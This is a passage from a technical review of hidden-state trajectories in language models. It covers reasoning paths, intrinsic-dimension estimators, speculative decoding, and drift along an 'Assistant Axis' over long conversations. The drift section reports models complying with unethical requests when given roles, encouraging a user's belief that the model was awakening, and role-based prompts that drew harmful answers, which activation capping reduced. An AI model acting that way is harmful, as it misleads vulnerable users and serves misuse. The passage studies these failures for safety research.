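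Qwen and Llama models then read these texts without generating anything. The team averaged the last-layer hidden states over all the tokens in a step, which gave one point per step. They compared texts by position (the cosine between matching points), by velocity (the cosine between matching movements from one point to the next) and by the correlation between their sequences of Menger curvatures. For Qwen3 0.6B, the average similarities were:

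| What the texts have in common | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Logic, with the steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Position depends mostly on language, whereas velocity and curvature are most similar when the logic is the same. The other five models gave similar results. Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic governs how the path moves, and they present this as evidence that language models do more than recombine surface patterns.

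However, texts with the same logic also share formatting and sentence forms. GPT-5 was instructed to keep the number and order of the steps and to start every line with the same bracketed number. Many of the conclusions also include references such as "from [1] and [5]". Where the English weather text has an "if... then" sentence or a short statement of fact, the German finance text has the same kind of sentence in the same place. Such patterns could make the path move in similar ways even if the logic had no effect on it. Shuffling the steps disrupts both the sentence forms and the logic, so it can't separate their effects.

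Zhou and colleagues also treat the points as samples from a smooth curve. They construct such a curve by fading in each token gradually, which a model never does when it reads or writes. They acknowledge that no experiment can strictly verify that the points lie on a smooth curve, because text comes in separate tokens. The similarity results don't depend on this assumption.

### Comparisons still missing

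All three studies link the shape of a path to features that are also visible in the text, such as changes of strategy, step numbers and the form of sentences. Gjølbye and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also agree that length accounts for part of the raw differences but probably not for all of them. None of the three tests whether the path improves on a strong classifier that reads the same text. Each study also leaves more specific comparisons open:

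| Study | What it leaves uncontrolled | A comparison that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | the exact effect of length, and differences in the kind of problem | random paths of the same lengths, put through the same correction |
| Sun and colleagues | token position, and the difficulty of the problem | different steps at the same position, and right and wrong solutions to the same problem |
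| Zhou and colleagues | sentence form, step length and references to earlier steps | valid and invalid arguments with the same sentence forms |

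## Measurements of drift across a conversation

In a conversation, a path that follows every token mixes the model's words with the user's. Researchers who want to follow a model over many turns therefore usually reduce each of its replies to one point. They average the hidden states over the reply's tokens at one layer, then project the average onto a chosen direction:

$$\bar h_k=\frac{1}{|T_k|}\sum_{t\in T_k}h_t,\qquad p_k=\bar h_k\cdot v.$$

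Here $T_k$ is the set of tokens in the model's $k$-th reply, $|T_k|$ is their number, and $v$ is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction. Plotting $p_k$ against $k$ gives one line for the whole conversation, which shows only movement along $v$. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates and $v$ were (0.6, 0.8). A reply whose average hidden state is (5, 10) has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. If the next reply's average is (1, 13), its projection is also 11, even though the average has moved a distance of 5.

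Averaging the hidden states in a reply removes most of what is specific to single words and keeps what they share, such as topic and style. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, compare this to a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and blocks fast ones. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features, on averaged turns from a Qwen model. One reply wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The features learned from averages indicated that the answer was incorrect, while those learned from single tokens reflected only digits and arithmetic. The team chose this example by hand, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it. Lubana and colleagues found that the slowly changing part of the hidden states also follows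 smooth paths through exchanges between a user and an assistant.

Drift is a change in $p_k$ that lasts over several replies and would remain if the user went back to an earlier question. If a user asks for code, then a ghost story, then more code, the projection may fall and recover only because the subject changed. Researchers can distinguish drift from a change of subject by asking the model the same question early and late in the conversation.

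### The Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful AI assistant, but the models can also play other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model is from its default character. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and drew up a list of 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different instructions to play it, giving 1,200 answers. Another language model judged whether each answer was in character. The team then averaged the hidden states over the answers to get one vector per role, and defined the axis as

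$$v\;\propto\;\bar h_{\text{default}}-\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r,$$

where $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ comes from the model answering the same questions as itself, and $R$ is the number of roles it played fully. A high projection means that a reply resembles the default assistant. The direction in which the role vectors vary most is similar to this axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The subtraction alone doesn't guarantee that, so the axis seems to reflect a real division among the roles.

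Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user. With each simulated user, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. In coding and writing, the projections mostly stayed in the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they ended up much lower for all three models studied and all three simulated users. Gemma's projections also fell in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

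The simulated users had instructions to evoke "interesting persona behavior", so real users may cause less drift. But the coding conversations drifted little under the same instructions, so the difference between subjects is more convincing than the amount of drift.

The published curves are also averages over many conversations, and a smooth average can hide sudden changes. Suppose 15 conversations each drop from 10 to 0 in a single step, but each at a different turn. The average falls steadily, even though no conversation drifts gradually. Each point on a curve also includes only the conversations that lasted that long, so later points may average over a different set of conversations than earlier ones.

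Fifteen turns may also be too few to see drift in coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured changes in the behaviour of 23 models during long programming sessions, in which a model works through many steps on its own. Some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed.

### The latest message and the earlier conversation

Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning, and used them to predict the projection of the next reply. The R squared was between 0.53 and 0.77, but only 0.10 when they predicted how much the projection changed from the previous reply. They conclude that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's earlier position.

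The low score for the change may seem to contradict this, but a path without any memory would produce it too. Suppose that the projection depends only on the latest message $u_k$, so $p_k=f(u_k)$, and that the values for successive messages have a correlation of $\rho$. The current value then accounts for a share

$$R^2=\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of the variance in the change $p_k-p_{k-1}$. If $\rho$ is 0.8, because users usually stay on one subject, the result is 0.1, even though the latest message determines the position completely.

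The high score for position doesn't rule out memory either, because the user's message depends on the conversation so far. One of the messages that moved models away from the assistant begins "You're still hedging", which a user would write only after the model had hedged. Placing the same final message after different conversations would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the history.

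In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ran a small test in which they changed a model's stored history of a conversation but not the text. In the conversation, a user gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. They shifted the key-value cache entries for the model's earlier replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis in layers 32 to 47, then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. The model's stored record of its own replies can therefore influence its character, at least in this one conversation.

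They also capped the axis during the model's replies only and found that the projections over the user's messages hardly changed. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user at those tokens. A simpler explanation is that the hidden states there mostly reflect the user's words, which came from the same scripted conversation. In either case, the average should include only the model's own tokens.

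Recent text can still outweigh a long history. *ContextEcho* found that inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored a model's usual manner. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. The projection dropped, then returned to the normal range after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests, but after these explanations it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

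Lu and colleagues see this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". But a system returns to an attractor by itself, and here the user's requests pulled the model back. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that a model without a human partner settles into the character that training reinforced most. A good test would start conversations without a human from very different characters and check whether the model's hidden states end up close together.

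### Harmful replies and activation capping

To test whether position on the axis matters for safety, Lu and colleagues had models answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then asked a harmful one. They used 2,750 openings and 440 harmful questions. The projection of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Openings near the assistant end rarely led to harmful replies. Far from that end, the rate depended heavily on the role. An angel and a demon had similar projections, but the demon gave more harmful replies. The roles came from explicit instructions, so this experiment doesn't show how often gradual drift leads to harm.

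The team's more direct test was activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a threshold $\tau$ while the model runs:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0).$$

If $\tau$ is 10, a hidden state with a projection of 7 moves 3 units along the axis, and one with a projection of 12 does not change. Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 answers, which is close to the default assistant's average. They applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

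Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tried to get harmful answers by giving the model a role. Without capping, between 65% and 89% of these prompts worked, so at least a quarter still worked with it. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The team chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on the same tests, which may make the result look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

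Capping also changed replies late in long conversations. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that the model was awakening, even after the user said relatives were worried. When the team replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and no longer supported the delusion. A real user would have responded differently to the new replies, so a replay can't show how the whole conversation would have gone.

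### Directions that change their meaning

A drift graph is easy to interpret only if the direction means the same thing at the end of the conversation as at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this for a direction that separates true answers from false ones. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, and trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". If $\phi(q,a)$ is the classifier's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, their measure is

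$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\big],$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the direction has reversed.

The margin became negative after the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two deliberately wrong answers. The classifier might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so the team retrained it with opposite-day examples to make it pick out true answers in both situations.

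They then inserted two longer conversations into the context. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The retrained direction still separated true from false answers on general science, but it reversed for questions related to the conversation. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

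| Correct answers by Gemma 3 27B | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Questions about its consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Questions about chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The study counts the model as correct when it denies having conscious experiences, but whether models have them is disputed. The chakra questions are less ambiguous.

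Gemma had not written either conversation. When the team held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, the direction reversed again. In a scripted argument between two models, it switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science fiction stories on similar subjects had much less effect. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

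These results are a problem for any measure that relies on a fixed direction $v$. Suppose a hidden state stores a quantity $c$ along a unit vector $w$ that depends on the context, so $h=cw$. At first $w=v$, and the projection onto $v$ is $c$. If the context later turns $w$ into $-v$, the projection becomes $-c$ even though $c$ hasn't changed, and the graph looks the same as if $c$ had changed sign.

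The model's answers changed as well, so the direction may all along have measured what the model would assert in its current role. The team's steering experiment is stronger evidence that a direction's effect can change. They trained another direction on the hidden state just before the answer. A push along this direction made "yes" more likely with no earlier conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but less likely after the chakras conversation.

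*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that a direction trained to measure which tasks the default assistant prefers also influenced the choices of other characters. In open-ended answers, steering along it seemed to make an evil character more evil. A high value on such a direction can therefore mean different things for different characters.

Role-play doesn't always reverse a model's representation of truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that this representation shifted much less during role-play than under emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general.

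Lu and colleagues extracted the Assistant Axis from answers to single questions, then used it up to 15 turns into a conversation. The replays with capping suggest that the axis keeps its effect in some long conversations. Extracting it again after many turns and comparing the two directions would be a more direct check. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) makes a similar comparison between languages, using 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Two English versions of the axis had a cosine of 0.969, but the cosine between the English axis and those of other languages averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The default assistant's average projection was below the English capping threshold in all 30 other languages. A user who switches from English to Swahili could therefore cause an apparent drift away from the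 assistant without any change in the model's character.

### What one projection can show

If the language and the question stay the same, a lasting change in the projection shows that the model's replies have moved along the chosen direction, and roughly when they did. If capping or steering still has the expected effect late in the conversation, there is good reason to interpret the change the same way as at the start.

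The projection still leaves out most of how replies differ. Lu and colleagues found that all the directions separating their roles together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation among ordinary chat replies. Because each point is an average, a reply that begins with a refusal and ends by helping may look like one that is mildly cautious throughout. *"Many Are My Names"* (2026) therefore uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction of the assistant's character.

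Tracking several directions can distinguish replies that look identical along a single direction. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) projects every token of a chain of thought onto several character directions, which gives a separate line for each direction. Der and colleagues describe each turn with about 128 active features. With either method, any of the directions can still change its meaning during a conversation.

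## Estimates of how many dimensions the paths occupy

A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates could vary in 4,096 independent ways, but the states a model produces may vary in far fewer. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which they spread out locally. Points along a thin wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if the wire bends, and points on a crumpled sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimension of 2. A low estimate for hidden states would suggest, but not prove, that a few variables govern how a model writes.

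Researchers use the term for three different sets of points:

- The states on a single path, in order. The dimension describes how the path fills the region it keeps coming back to.
- The cloud of tokens in one text, regardless of order. These can be the very same points, but the question is how varied the text's hidden states are.
- The states at one token position, such as the 200th, across many texts.

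The dimension across texts can be far higher than that of any one path. If the paths of 1,000 texts were straight lines in unrelated directions, each path would have a dimension of 1, but the 1,000 states at token 200 could have a dimension in the hundreds. Lubana and colleagues found that the dimension across texts grows with position, but this doesn't mean that any single path becomes more complex.

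### Three estimators

The correlation dimension, which the physicists Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia introduced in 1983, comes from counting close pairs. For $N$ points, the correlation sum is the share of pairs closer than a radius $\varepsilon$:

$$C(\varepsilon)=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf 1\big[\|x_i-x_j\|<\varepsilon\big],\qquad C(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{d}.$$

Halving the radius $\varepsilon$ halves the fraction $C$ of pairs of points within that distance of each other if the points lie along a curve, and quarters it if they lie on a surface. The dimension $d$ is the slope of $\log C$ plotted against $\log\varepsilon$.

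TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. Let $\mu_i$ be the distance from point $i$ to its second neighbour divided by the distance to its first. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if the points spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface, this ratio follows a Pareto law, in which the chance that it exceeds $m$ is $m^{-d}$. On a wire, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first half of the time. In ten dimensions this happens about once in a thousand cases. The average of $\ln\mu_i$ is $1/d$, which gives the estimate

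$$\hat d=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\mu_i}.$$

Take four points on a line, at 0, 1, 3 and 7:

| Point | Nearest distance | Second distance | $\mu$ | $\ln\mu$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |

The logarithms add up to about 2.6, so the estimate is 4/2.6, or about 1.5. The true value is 1, but four points are far too few for an accurate estimate.

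A cruder method counts how many principal components it takes to hold 90% of the variance. If $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the variances along the components, the count is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\sum_j\lambda_j}\ge 0.9.$$

This count measures only flat directions, so a circle counts as two-dimensional although its intrinsic dimension is 1. The count also can't exceed the number of points minus one. Gjølbye and colleagues computed this count and TwoNN for single paths, and both depended on the length of the answer. At their stride of ten tokens, a chain of thought with 500 tokens gives only about 50 points, which limits the count to about 49.

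### Text as a path through next-token distributions

The best-known estimates for text don't use hidden states directly. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024), in *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*, had GPT-2 XL and other models read long books and recorded the probabilities for the next word at each position. A book then becomes a path through the space of probability distributions. They measured the distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ with the Fisher–Rao distance,

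$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\sum_w\sqrt{p(w)\,q(w)},$$

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and $\pi$ when they have no word in common. Two positions in a book are close if the model expects much the same words next, even if the positions are hundreds of pages apart.

| What the model read | Correlation dimension |
| --- | --- |
| English books | 6.4 |
| Chinese books | 6.8 |
| Japanese books | 7.3 |
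| German books | 5.8 |
| English books with the words shuffled | 13.0 |
| English books, read by GPT-2 XL with random weights | about 80 |

With a dimension of 6.5, halving the radius within which two contexts count as the same multiplies the number of distinct contexts by about 90, since $2^{6.5}\approx 90$. Du and Tanaka-Ishii treat 6.5 as a lower bound, because two contexts can lead to the same predictions for the next word but different predictions for the words after it.

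Du and Tanaka-Ishii's result depends on keeping only the positions where no word had a probability of 50% or more. For *Don Quixote*, this gave a straight line with a slope of 6.42. When they kept every position, the slope at small distances fell below 2. The omitted positions include those where one word is nearly certain, and the distributions at those positions crowd together near the same few extreme points. Du and Tanaka-Ishii reproduced this crowding with independent random draws, which have no dynamics.

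In 2025, Du and Tanaka-Ishii switched to Euclidean distances between vectors of log-probabilities. Across 60 long articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average dimension was again near 6.5 for well-trained models. Source code in C, Java and Python had a dimension of about 5, and endlessly repeated symbols had a dimension of 1.83. Converting ten Japanese novels to a purely phonetic script cut the vocabulary to about a tenth of its size but moved the average only from 6.44 to 6.57, so the measure doesn't simply reflect vocabulary size.

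The amount of context has a larger effect. The dimension was about 3 with only one previous token as context, rose to about 8 with 32 tokens, and then fell to about 6.5 with longer contexts. Du and Tanaka-Ishii suggest that a little context reveals more differences between positions, and that adding much more lets the model identify which of those differences are redundant. The dimension also depends on the model as well as the text. One article containing a long list of obscure philosophers had a dimension of 3.56 with Qwen2.5-7B and 8.49 with Falcon3-10B.

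At very small distances, the last layer's hidden states should have the same dimension as the log-probabilities, because the log-probabilities are a smooth function of the normalised hidden state, and a smooth, reversible change of coordinates preserves dimension at that scale. Real texts have too few points to reach such distances, so their measured dimensions can still differ.

### Clouds of tokens, and comparisons across layers

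Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, compared four estimators of intrinsic dimension on about 170,000 texts by people and language models. They treated the last-layer hidden states within each text as a cloud of points. Their preferred estimator measures how the length of the shortest network connecting a sample of these points grows as the sample gets larger. The four estimators agreed moderately well, and TwoNN differed most from the others.

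Most texts scored between 5 and 15, after the team had discarded those with estimates below 2 or above 18. Scientific writing averaged about 7.5 to 8, news and encyclopedia articles 8 to 9, and essays, forum posts and fiction 9 to 10.5. Pedashenko and colleagues conclude that scientific prose is "representationally simple" for current models. But scientific papers may score lower largely because they repeat technical terms, however difficult their arguments are. Texts with more varied vocabulary scored higher, texts whose sentences shared many words scored lower, and the estimates stayed about the same when the team destroyed a text's meaning but kept its pattern of repeated words.

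The team also estimated that the clouds span about 60 linear dimensions but have a local dimension of about 10, which means they are strongly curved. They inferred the figure of 60 indirectly, from the number of components at which explained variance correlated best with intrinsic dimension. Earlier researchers had used the dimension of the token cloud to detect machine-written text, because text from the first GPT models had lower values than human text. Pedashenko and colleagues note that this gap has shrunk with newer models.

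*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* compares layers and found that the dimension rose from the input to a peak in the middle layers in all six models tested. This shows how a set of points changes with depth, but reveals little about the path from token to token. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also gives one estimate per layer, but pools up to 30 generated tokens from each of 50 school mathematics problems. A point's nearest neighbours may be on the same path or in the answer to another question, so the estimate mixes variation along a path with variation between texts. Thirty tokens also cover little more than the opening of most solutions. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* avoids this mixing by applying TwoNN to the 100 nearest words in the same story, which gives a local dimension for the token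 cloud around each word.

### Too few points

A text of $N$ tokens has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the smallest correlation sum above zero is $2/(N(N-1))$, and the largest is 1. If the power law is to hold over a tenfold range of distances, $C$ must grow by a factor of $10^d$ within those limits. Hence

$$d\le\log_{10}\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\approx 2\log_{10}N-0.3.$$

The number of tokens, $N$, limits how high a correlation dimension can be reliably estimated. The physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle made this limit well known, and it is usually given as $2\log_{10}N$. With 1,000 tokens, the estimate can't reliably exceed about 6, even if the true value is 50. An estimate of 10 needs about 100,000 tokens.

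Du and Tanaka-Ishii's books have up to 150,000 words, which puts the limit near 10. Their straight line for *Don Quixote* covers seven orders of magnitude in $C$. At a slope of 6.42, that is about a twelvefold range of distances, which is wide enough to support the estimate. For shuffled text, the value of 13 can rest on at most a sixfold range, and the value of 80 on distances that differ by at most a third. Shuffled text is clearly less regular than ordinary text, but 80 is not a reliable count of its dimensions.

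The 2025 estimates use at most 20,000 tokens, and the fit covers only a thousandfold range of $C$. At a slope of 6.5, this corresponds to distances that vary by a factor of about three. Du and Tanaka-Ishii acknowledge that a finite text need not follow a power law, but they defend the estimated dimension as an informative description. Their defense is reasonable for comparing texts measured in the same way.

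TwoNN and similar methods don't need a tenfold range of distances, because they use only each point's nearest neighbours. They therefore work on short texts, but they can't show that the dimension stays the same at larger distances. Pedashenko and colleagues excluded texts under 150 tokens because the estimates were too variable.

### Neighbours in time, repeated tokens and the choice of distance

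Points can be close just because one comes right after the other. Distance in a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the pairs within a radius $\varepsilon$ are those separated by up to $(\varepsilon/s)^2$ steps of length $s$, and $C$ grows as $\varepsilon^2$. A random walk through 4,096 dimensions therefore has a correlation dimension of 2. Du and Tanaka-Ishii compare the values near 2 for repeated symbols to a random walk.

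TwoNN can also overestimate the dimension. If 1,000 points are evenly spaced along a straight line, every point except the two end points has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so its $\ln\mu$ is zero. The end points contribute $\ln 2$ each, and the estimate is $1000/(2\ln2)\approx721$ instead of 1.

The usual remedy is to ignore pairs fewer than a chosen number of steps apart, but Du and Tanaka-Ishii's formulas count every pair. In the 2025 work, the slope for a text of 20,000 tokens depends on about the 10,000 closest pairs, and a text of that length has 19,999 pairs of adjacent positions. Adjacent pairs probably don't dominate the closest 10,000, because next-word predictions usually change a lot from one word to the next. But the smallest distances are often between positions only a word or so apart, and repeating the fit without these pairs would show how much they matter.

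Repeated tokens create another kind of false neighbour. In models that don't add position vectors to the embeddings, every "the" enters the first layer as the same vector. If "the" makes up 50 of 1,000 tokens, those 50 points form 1,225 pairs at distance zero. The correlation sum then never drops below about 0.0025, and the slope at small distances is zero. For TwoNN, an exact duplicate makes the nearest distance zero and the ratio infinite, so Gjølbye and colleagues leave such points out. Near-duplicates in the early layers remain and lower the estimate.

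The estimate also depends on the choice of distance. If one outlier coordinate varies a hundred times as much as the others, two states are close only when they have similar values of that coordinate, and the cloud of states looks one-dimensional over a wide range of radii. Standardising the coordinates can raise the estimate without any change in the model. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) report fractal structure in hidden-state paths from greedy decoding and note that hidden-state spaces have no canonical distance.

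Even with a fixed distance measure, the estimated dimension depends on the range of radii. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, tracked the correlation dimension token by token as a model generated text. They found their earlier range, about 100 to 500, too sensitive to small changes in the path and switched to 500 to 1,200. They count a continuation as healthy if its dimension stays above 8 over 1,000 new tokens, although the average encyclopedia article scored about 6.5 under the earlier settings. With the 1,000-token prompt included, the path has 2,000 points, and for that many points the rule of thumb puts the highest measurable dimension at about 6.6. The threshold can still serve as a warning, because a sharp fall in dimension under fixed settings means the model's predictions have become less varied.

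### Why a low number doesn't show simple dynamics

None of the three estimators uses the order of the points. Shuffling the hidden states along a path does not change the correlation sum, the TwoNN estimate or the principal components, even though the shuffled sequence no longer follows any rule. Leaving out neighbours in time does use the order, but only to choose which pairs to discard.

A path can also have a low dimension and be impossible to predict. Start with a number between 0 and 1. At each step, divide it by three, then toss a coin and add 2/3 if it comes up heads. Du and Tanaka-Ishii's 2026 paper gives a formula for systems of this kind, in which the dimension is the randomness added per step divided by the rate of shrinking:

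$$d=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3}\approx0.63.$$

The path has a dimension below one, even though every step depends on a fair coin flip. If the flips were replaced with a novel encoded in zeros and ones, the points would stay within the same low-dimensional set, but predicting the next point would require a model of the novel. The dimension is low because the effect of old inputs fades quickly.

Very different texts can have similar dimensions. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) had GPT-4o write ordinary passages, deliberately disjointed ones and bland ones, and made repetitive passages by copying one sentence many times. The average dimension was 5.04 for the ordinary passages, 3.80 for the repetitive ones and 3.96 for the disjointed ones. Yet the model reading the passages could predict almost every next word in the repetitive ones, while it predicted the disjointed ones less well than ordinary text. To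 learn whether hidden states follow a simple rule, researchers have to try to predict the next state.

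## Prediction tests: whether the next hidden state is easier to predict than the next token

Whether the next hidden state is easier to predict than the next token depends on what counts as easy. It could mean that the path is smooth, so each state lies close to the one before, that a forecast lands close to the next state, as measured by R squared, or that the forecast leaves little uncertainty about the next state, as measured in bits. A path can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a path that alternates between two distant points is perfectly predictable but not smooth.

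Hidden-state paths don't seem to be smooth from one token to the next. Anderson's average cosine of about −0.4 between successive steps is consistent with a correlation of only 0.2 between neighbouring states. At that correlation, predicting that the state won't change gives an R squared of −0.6, which is worse than always predicting the average state. The best linear prediction from the last state alone gives an R squared of 0.04. A predictor that uses the whole past or a nonlinear rule may do much better.

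### Equal uncertainty in bits

The entropy of the next token, given the context $s_n$, is

$$H(y_{n+1}\mid s_n)=-\sum_w p(w\mid s_n)\,\log_2 p(w\mid s_n).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Three possible tokens with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% have an entropy of about 1.2 bits.

As Teoh and colleagues point out, once the next token is known, nothing about an ordinary transformer's next hidden state is left to chance. Since different contexts almost never share a hidden state, the three possible tokens lead to three different states, and each state has the same probability as its token. Therefore

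$$H(h_{n+1}\mid s_n)=H(y_{n+1}\mid s_n).$$

The next hidden state has exactly the same uncertainty as the next token, 1.2 bits in this example. A forecaster who sees the current hidden state but not the text can't do better, because having less information never lowers uncertainty on average.

The formula counts two hidden states as distinct however close together they are. Some forecasting models assign a probability density over hidden states, and their scores can't be compared with the entropy of a token. Doubling every coordinate of GPT-2 small's hidden states would add 768 bits to such a score, one for each coordinate, without making the states harder to predict.

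### Why R squared can still be high

R squared depends on how far apart the possible next states are. Suppose that one coordinate has a variance of 80 over a text. In every context, two tokens are equally likely, and they put the coordinate either 2 above or 2 below a value that the context determines. The best forecast is the midpoint, which is always wrong by 2, so

$$R^2=1-\frac{2^2}{80}=0.95.$$

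The forecast accounts for 95% of the variance and gives no hint of which token comes next. If the tokens moved the coordinate by only 0.2, R squared would be 0.9995, and one full bit would still be unknown. In general, the highest possible R squared is one minus the share of variance that comes from the choice of token:

| Equally likely next tokens | Share of variance from the choice | Highest R squared | Bits unknown |
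| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5% | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 5% | 0.95 | 10 |

A high R squared therefore doesn't show that a model's next words are already determined. The midpoint may also be a state the model never occupies, like the average belief of 0.692 in the two-state source.

### Drafting tokens from hidden states

Engineers have tested hidden-state forecasts on a large scale because good ones save money. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. If the draft model gave token $w$ probability $\hat p(w)$ and the large model gives it $p(w)$, the program accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p(w)/\hat p(w))$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution and discards the rest of the draft. The resulting text has the same probability distribution as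 text written by the large model alone.

Averaged over the draft model's own random choices, the chance of acceptance is

$$\sum_w \min\big(p(w),\hat p(w)\big).$$

If both models give the same two tokens 50% each, this sum is 1, so the program accepts every drafted token even though nobody could have predicted which of the two it would be. With random sampling, a high acceptance rate therefore shows only that the draft model's probabilities are close to the large model's. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so acceptance means that the drafted token was the large model's top choice.

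Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *EAGLE* that hidden states are more regular than tokens and so easier to extrapolate. Their draft model is a single transformer layer that forecasts the large model's next hidden state at the last layer. The large model's output matrix then turns the forecast into token probabilities. In a test with Vicuna 7B, an open-weight chat model, generation was 1.5 times as fast with a draft model that worked on tokens and 1.9 times as fast with one that worked on hidden states.

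The comparison doesn't show that the path of states is smoother than the text, because hidden states could be better inputs even if they changed erratically from one token to the next. They contain the results of dozens of layers of the large model's computation, whereas a one-layer draft model that starts from tokens has to work out the context almost from scratch.

EAGLE's biggest gain came from adding the token just sampled to the draft model's input. After "I", the large model might generate "am" or "always", and these lead to different hidden states. The state at "I" doesn't indicate which token was chosen, so a draft model given only that state can't determine which hidden state to predict. Adding the chosen token raised the speedup from 1.9x to 2.8x. Adding the tokens without the newest one helped only modestly, so most of the gain came from identifying the chosen token.

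Predicting the average of two possible hidden states can badly distort the probabilities of the next word. Suppose that after "am" the next word is "happy" with a probability of 90%, "wanted" with 1% and some third word with 9%, and that after "always" the probabilities of "happy" and "wanted" are swapped. If we ignore the final normalisation, averaging the two last-layer states averages their logits, which gives about 34% for "happy", 34% for "wanted" and 32% for the third word. The third word is now more than three times as likely as it is after either "am" or "always".

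The speedups of 1.9 and 2.8 come from greedy decoding, where the current state already determines the next token. Supplying the token still helped because it is hard for a single layer to work out which of tens of thousands of vocabulary entries scores highest. The draft model also learned from existing dialogues, in which the next word is often not the large model's top choice, so during training the current state did not determine the next token.

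When the draft model is given the token, its hidden-state forecasts stay usable for several steps. For Vicuna 7B under greedy decoding, the program accepted 79% of first drafted tokens, which the draft model based entirely on real hidden states. When the draft model relied on one, two, three or four of its own forecasts, the acceptance rates were 74%, 72%, 73% and 67%, respectively. Each rate counts only cases where all earlier drafted tokens were accepted, so the later rates come from easier stretches of text. Multiplying the five rates gives about a 21% chance that five drafted tokens in a row are accepted.

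### Dropping the hidden state as a target

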